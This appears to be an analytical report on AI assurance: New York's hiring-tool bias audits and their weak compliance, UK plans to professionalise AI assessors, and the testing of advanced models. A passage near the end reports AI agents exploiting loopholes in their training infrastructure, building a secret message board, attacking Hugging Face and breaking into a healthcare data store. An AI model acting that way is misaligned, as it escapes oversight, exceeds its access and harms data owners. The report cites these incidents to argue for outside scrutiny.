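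Most AI assurance is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can skip it. But New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring and promotion tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. The auditor calculates the same ratio as in the CV-screening example, comparing each group with the most selected group, but the law sets no pass mark.

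For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the results in autumn 2023, as a job applicant might. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers send only after someone applies, so the true figures may be somewhat higher.

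A low count does not prove that employers were breaking the law, because the law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. If two employers use the same software but give it different weight, only one may need an audit. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" because nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing report means a violation, a tool outside the law's scope or no tool at all. Company law, by contrast, makes clear which companies need a financial audit.

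Only nine of the 386 published ratios fell below the 0.8 benchmark. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below it, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Those clients may have had sound legal reasons. A low ratio could help someone bring a discrimination case, which could cost far more than the city's fine of up to $1,500 a day.

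Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. They found 116, covering about 2% of the 500 largest American companies. News outlets had reported that the law would make firms prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", another example of the expectation gap. The audits couldn't support that claim, partly because many applicants had not stated their sex or race. Gerchick and colleagues illustrate the ratio with 100 men, of whom 50 advance, and 100 women, of whom 40 do, which gives 0.8. If another 50 applicants left the question about sex blank and five of them advanced, the published ratio would still be 0.8. But if all 50 were women, the true rate for women would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would fall to 0.6. This is only one possibility, but the published ratio can't rule it out.

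Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the rules also leave the auditor to work out how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. That would matter less if the city checked the audits carefully. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible department had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same audits and found at least 17 potential cases. When the staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of their calls never reached the department. The department has agreed to make most of the recommended changes.

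New York City made AI audits compulsory and created a market for auditors, but without most of the things that make compulsory audits effective in accounting, including a clear scope, criteria for a good result and a regulator able to spot bad work. Its experience therefore doesn't show that compulsory AI audits can't work.

### What the critics would change

Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, doubt that professional audits are the best model. They reviewed 341 academic audit studies from 2018 to 2022, along with work by journalists, campaigners, law firms, consultancies and government bodies. They found that only some of this work led to consequences such as a redesign, a ban or a new rule. Journalists had the most effect, but campaigners and public-interest lawyers were also effective. The British group Foxglove, for example, helped force the withdrawal of the algorithm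 that graded A-levels. These investigators mostly lacked privileged access and accreditation, but they named a target and demanded a specific remedy.

The ranking deserves some caution, because Birhane and colleagues compared a wide range of academic papers with a few prominent news organisations and campaign groups, which are known because of their successes. Investigations by such groups also tend to come after the harm, while an employer choosing software wants evidence beforehand. Still, they serve people who can't commission an audit, which the accounting model does badly. Shareholders can at least vote on their company's auditor, but job applicants have no say in who examines the software that ranks them.

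Raji and colleagues want to give such outsiders a formal role. They propose a national system for reporting harm from algorithms, which would help direct audits to where they are needed, and an oversight board to vet auditors and police their independence. Preferably, a regulator or central fund would choose or pay the auditors, rather than the company being audited. Every audit would go into a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to approved applicants. A register would have spared Wright and colleagues their search and made it harder for New York employers to hide a bad result. Raji and colleagues admit that their evidence is selective and comes from very different industries, and that one reform, such as access, may be useless without another, such as independence.

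Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent AI audit standards board that would keep revising audit methods as systems change. The board would have auditors examine a developer's management and safety culture as well as its models, and report safety failures even when the developer had fixed them before release. Manheim and colleagues argue that a developer who submits an unsafe system for audit has already failed to build a safe one, and that fixing the specific faults is unlikely to solve the whole problem.

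Manheim and colleagues credit the US Financial Accounting Standards Board with requiring auditors to report misstatements, but that board writes the standards for companies' accounts, and other bodies write the standards for auditors. The difference matters because AI lacks both kinds of standard. A board for audit methods could tell an assessor how many applicants to test and which records to demand, but the assessor would still not know what ratio is acceptable. Manheim and colleagues mostly leave such requirements to lawmakers and regulators, although at one point they want standards bodies to set tests that a model must pass before release. They also leave the audit board's funding to be negotiated among AI companies, auditors and governments. If the companies pay for it, the board will have the same conflict of interest that KPMG had with Carillion.

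## Has the assurance market developed as hoped?

The CDEI hoped that Britain would have a thriving assurance ecosystem by the end of 2026. On size alone, its forecast has done reasonably well. In November 2024 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), by then the CDEI's parent department, published the first survey of the market, *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI*. It estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, employing 12,572 people on it and generating £1.01 billion in gross value added (the value of what they produced minus the goods and services they bought in). That is about a quarter of the value of the cyber security sector in 2019, which the CDEI had used as its comparison.

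Most of these firms don't specialise in assurance, however.

| Type of firm | Number | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers | 225 | 43% |
| Diversified firms | 182 | 35% |
| Specialised AI assurance firms | 84 | 16% |
| In-house adopters | 33 | 6% |

The 84 specialists, mostly small businesses, accounted for about £360 million, a little over a third of the total. A government study of the whole AI sector had found only 17 such firms in 2023, and DSIT took the increase as a sign of rapid growth. Some of the increase may reflect a more thorough search, since the later study looked specifically for assurance firms.

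The count also uses a broad definition of assurance that includes consultancy, training and advice on procedures as well as tools that test AI systems, so a firm that helps managers write an AI policy counts alongside one that measures a hiring tool's selection rates. The count leaves out charities and universities because they don't sell commercial services.

The market is meant to provide independent evidence, but AI developers are its largest group of suppliers. They know their own systems best, but the CDEI had doubted that buyers would trust them to check their own products. Members of the public in DSIT's focus groups also distrusted assurance that came only from a profit-seeking developer. The £1.01 billion is therefore a poor measure of how much independent checking goes on.

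### Two forecasts from one starting point

DSIT expected the market to grow from £1.01 billion in 2024 to £6.53 billion by 2035, or about 18% a year for 11 years. Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* says the estimate was based on growth continuing at roughly the rate of the previous five years. Many young industries grow that fast for a while, but few sustain it for 11 years.

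Ten months later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) raised the forecast to £18.8 billion, which would need growth of about 30% a year from the same starting figure. The old forecast allowed for many of the assurance market's barriers to remain, but the new one assumed that Britain would remove the barriers to widespread AI adoption, so it is better read as an ambition than a prediction. The roadmap also put the number of companies at "over 524" in its foreword and the number of "UK-based assurance firms" at 161 in its introduction, without reconciling the two.

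Ministers, BCS (the British Computer Society) and techUK were still quoting the 2024 estimate of £1.01 billion in mid-2026. They may be right that the market has grown since, but the estimate is too old to show it.

### Weak demand and uncertain quality

In 2021 the CDEI found that companies wanted assurance mainly to protect their reputations, and DSIT found the same three years later. DSIT surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries, and only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK regulations. Nearly all knew of risk assessments (98%) and compliance audits (94%), which long predate AI. Fewer had heard of bias audits (62%) or red teaming (35%).

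Ignorance is only part of the explanation. Frontier Economics identified four barriers in the market, and the CV-screening example shows how each could discourage a sensible employer from buying an audit. The first is unequal information, since the employer can't easily tell a good auditor from a bad one. The second is that the employer would bear the whole cost of the audit, while much of the gain from a fairer tool would go to applicants. The third is uncertainty about the AI market, which gives the employer a reason to wait in case the tool or the rules soon change. The fourth is poor coordination, because auditors want to see demand before they invest in new methods, and buyers want to see proven methods before they pay. Better publicity would do little about the second barrier, which calls for a legal duty, a subsidy or pressure from customers.

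The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum found that British buyers seeking assurance were increasingly looking to foreign legislation, including the EU's AI Act and New York's law on hiring tools. This suggests that legal duties create demand, even across borders, though New York's experience shows that the resulting audits may not be worth much.

Buyers who want assurance have trouble judging its quality. DSIT found nothing in place to check whether the products on sale could identify and reduce harm. It cited research by the World Privacy Forum, a non-profit group, which found that 38% of the AI governance tools it examined mentioned, recommended or used measures that could themselves cause harm. Because that figure counts tools that only mentioned such measures, it doesn't mean that 38% of the tools were harmful.

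Progress also differs between sectors. DSIT found the strongest demand where people were already used to managing risk, as in financial services and pharmaceuticals. In defence, however, techUK's *Growing the UK's AI assurance market in defence and security* (March 2026) describes problems with both supply and demand, and a mixture of early adopters and organisations that had barely started.

### DSIT chooses to build a profession

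DSIT had promised a plan for independent assurance by the end of 2024 and published it in September 2025. It named four problems: uncertain quality, a shortage of skilled people, assessors' lack of access to information, and too little innovation. All four concern the supply of assurance, although DSIT's own survey had also found weak demand.

DSIT considered three options for improving quality. *Professionalisation* would certify or register individual assessors who could show that they had the right skills. *Process certification* would give a quality mark to a particular method, such as a bias audit. *Accreditation* would apply to whole firms. In the CV-screening case, professionalisation would cover the person who calculates the selection ratio, process certification would cover the procedure that person follows, and accreditation would cover the firm that signs the report. DSIT left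 certification of the tool itself out of the plan.

DSIT chose professionalisation over certifying methods or accrediting firms because it thought the market and its standards were too immature for either. Certifying a method could imply a consensus that did not exist, and would make the method harder to update as practice improved. It could also be slow and expensive. DSIT pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of IT products, where approval took six months to a year on average and the cost deterred many firms. Accrediting whole firms was difficult because they offered such different services, and few standards existed to accredit them against.

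The CDEI had recommended nearly the reverse. In 2021 it thought it too early to choose a model for the profession and suggested starting by accrediting particular certification schemes. DSIT's sequence has a practical advantage, since assessors can be held to a code of conduct requiring honesty and independence before anyone agrees on how to measure fairness. But an exam for bias auditors will have to test some method of bias auditing, so professionalisation only postpones the disagreement about methods. DSIT accepted that it was too early to set up a regulated professional body and proposed starting with auditors, whose work was relatively mature.

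The shortage of skills is easier to document. In research for DSIT, the Alan Turing Institute found that AI auditors need to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance. It also found that assurance firms mostly train auditors in house because outside courses are expensive or of little practical use. People who want to enter the field have no clear route. But demand for training seems strong. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports a survey in which four in five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification in AI. BCS is a professional body, so its members probably value qualifications more than most.

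The plan is cautious about access. DSIT noted that some assessments need only documents, while others require access to the inner workings of a model. It also acknowledged that companies may withhold material for commercial reasons, or share too much and create a security risk. Its immediate remedy was to map what each kind of assessment requires, as a basis for good-practice guidelines. Companies and assessors could then at least agree on terms before signing a contract. But a company could still refuse access, and an assessor with no right to it would have to accept the refusal or turn down the work.

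### The consortium's first months

DSIT gave the AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium, which ministers announced in June 2026, the job of preparing a profession. BCS leads it, and its other founding members include the accreditation body UKAS, the British Standards Institution, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of AI on society. The accountants' institute ICAEW, which the CDEI had wanted in a similar forum in 2021, is not a founding member. techUK runs an advisory group for industry.

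The consortium has an initial term of one year, according to BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI*. In that time it is supposed to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework for assessors, and to set out what information they require from clients. BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly* also lists a process for registering assessors and recommendations on data standards, compatibility with European and American rules, and how the profession should grow. The harder decisions come later, including whether to certify assessors or only register them. In *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026), techUK expects certification to begin with AI auditing.

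In late September the consortium was still working on the code, the skills framework and the information map, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026), the notice for a meeting to discuss progress. The consortium was only a few months old, so this is no sign of failure. But five years after the CDEI's roadmap, with the deadline weeks away, Britain still has no professional body that sets and upholds standards for AI assessors. techUK listed this among the market's problems, though it also reported that investors, insurers and purchasing teams increasingly wanted evidence of assurance.

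Before BCS took charge of the consortium, it had called for AI assurance professionals to be registered, and it already sells a certificate in building AI ethically, so it could gain from a new register. Any professional body with the expertise to run one would have a similar interest. The Ada Lovelace Institute is the founding member whose work is closest to the interests of people affected by AI. It had examined professional certification in *Going pro?* (July 2025), and its researcher Lara Groves said at the launch that a professional assurance sector would help developers and users of AI demonstrate that their systems were trustworthy and reliable. Certification can show that an assessor has certain skills, but whether it also leads to honest reports will depend on who pays the assessor and whether anyone can remove bad assessors from the register. Assessors can also choose not to sign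 a voluntary code.

### Certifying the certifiers

DSIT put off accreditation to develop a profession first, but accreditation has gone further in one narrow area. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI, including who is responsible for risks and how the organisation reviews them. A company can hire a certification body to check that it meets the standard. In 2025 UKAS ran a pilot to accredit these bodies. The first group included Schellman Compliance and TÜV UK, and 12 more organisations were applying.

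ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets requirements for the certifiers. It adds AI-specific rules to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. A company follows one standard, a certifier checks the company under another, and UKAS checks the certifier. This arrangement is the nearest thing in AI assurance to the supervision that accountants face.

The chain covers only management, though, so a certified vendor could still sell a CV-screening tool that favours men. Good management should make this less likely, since the vendor would have to assign someone to look for such risks, but the certificate doesn't show an employer the tool's selection rates. Standards for measuring bias do exist, and the British Standards Institution uses one in a service that tests algorithms and datasets. In 2025 DSIT described efforts to certify such testing methods as "few and far between".

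### What became of the CDEI

In February 2024 the government renamed the CDEI, which had drawn up the original plan, the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The new name removed "ethics" and added "adoption", and according to DSIT's *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, it better reflected the organisation's mission. By then the organisation was a directorate inside DSIT, not the statutory body that ministers had envisaged in 2018.

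In January 2025 DSIT split up the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit. The unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025) announced that its public sector work would go to the Government Digital Service, its research on public attitudes to a digital inclusion team, and its work on the assurance ecosystem to the new AI Opportunities Unit. The stated aim was to put specialists closer to the people driving adoption, and they may well have more influence there. But the move placed assurance in a unit devoted to AI's opportunities, and some charities and academics had worried from the start that the CDEI would be too close to industry to challenge it.

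Then, on 22 July 2026, the government announced in *Machinery of Government changes* that it would break up DSIT and divide its functions among other departments. AI strategy went to the Cabinet Office, and science and innovation to an enlarged business department. The consortium was starting work that same week, and BCS was waiting to hear which department would be responsible for it, as Penketh reported in *All change in government departments for the tech sector*. Counting that department, the assurance ecosystem has now had three official homes in under two years, though it depends on government to bring its parts together.

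### The most advanced AI

The CDEI designed its ecosystem around a buyer who relies on an assessor's findings. This suits a hiring tool reasonably well, but is a worse fit for the most capable general-purpose models, which a handful of companies build and which could harm people who never bought or used them. A hospital might pay to find out whether a model summarises its records accurately, but it has little reason to pay to test whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

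Public institutes and a few specialist groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, do much of the outside testing of advanced AI models. Britain's AI Security Institute studies the risks of advanced AI and tests ways to reduce them. DSIT noted that the institute concentrates on security risks and does not cover assurance across the whole AI supply chain. An employer choosing recruitment software built on an advanced model may therefore be unable to get it fully checked, because the institute does not test for bias in recruitment and the employer's auditor may be unable to examine the underlying model.

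DSIT thought private assurance firms were poorly placed to close this gap, since they often can't see how developers build their systems and have little commercial reason to invest in new methods. Secure enclaves can widen access by letting an evaluator test a model in a protected computing environment, without the developer handing the model over. The AI Security Institute, the developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have piloted them. An enclave can protect trade secrets during a test, but the developer still has to agree to it.

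Events in 2026 exposed a further difficulty. O'Sullivan reported that in July about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) began communicating with one another, exploited loopholes in their training infrastructure and built a secret message board. About 700 of them then targeted Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September the Australian government revealed that OpenAI agents had also broken into a national store of healthcare data in June. OpenAI said it had discovered the break-in only in August.

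Emma Logan, BCS's deputy president, referred to such incidents in a speech calling for assurance to become a profession. They strengthen the case for outside scrutiny, but they also show what a profession alone could not provide. The CDEI's chain of evidence begins with a developer who can say what its system does, but for about two months OpenAI did not know. An auditor who tested a finished model before release could have missed behaviour that began during training. To catch it, someone would have needed continuous access to the company's internal records and the authority to report what they found. A voluntary code of ethics can't require a developer to grant either.

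DSIT recognised that advanced AI needed new assurance methods. In its 2025 roadmap, it said that AI matching or exceeding people at most cognitive tasks was "increasingly likely" in the near future, and it announced an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund to help assessors keep up. In January 2026, the National Physical Laboratory said that it would lead a new Centre for AI Measurement as a "cornerstone" of the fund. The centre is meant to develop reliable measurements and help companies bring testing tools to market. The government awarded the contract directly to the laboratory. It is worth £10.5 million before tax and is due to run for four years from April 2026, according to Find a Tender (2026), the government's procurement site.

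If the £10.5 million for the shared laboratory comes from the fund, it will use nearly all of the fund, although techUK was still expecting the fund to open for applications in September. A shared laboratory is a sensible investment because every assessor could use a sound test once it exists, and no single firm would have much reason to pay for one. But the money amounts to about £2.6 million a year over four years, and the systems being tested can change within months.
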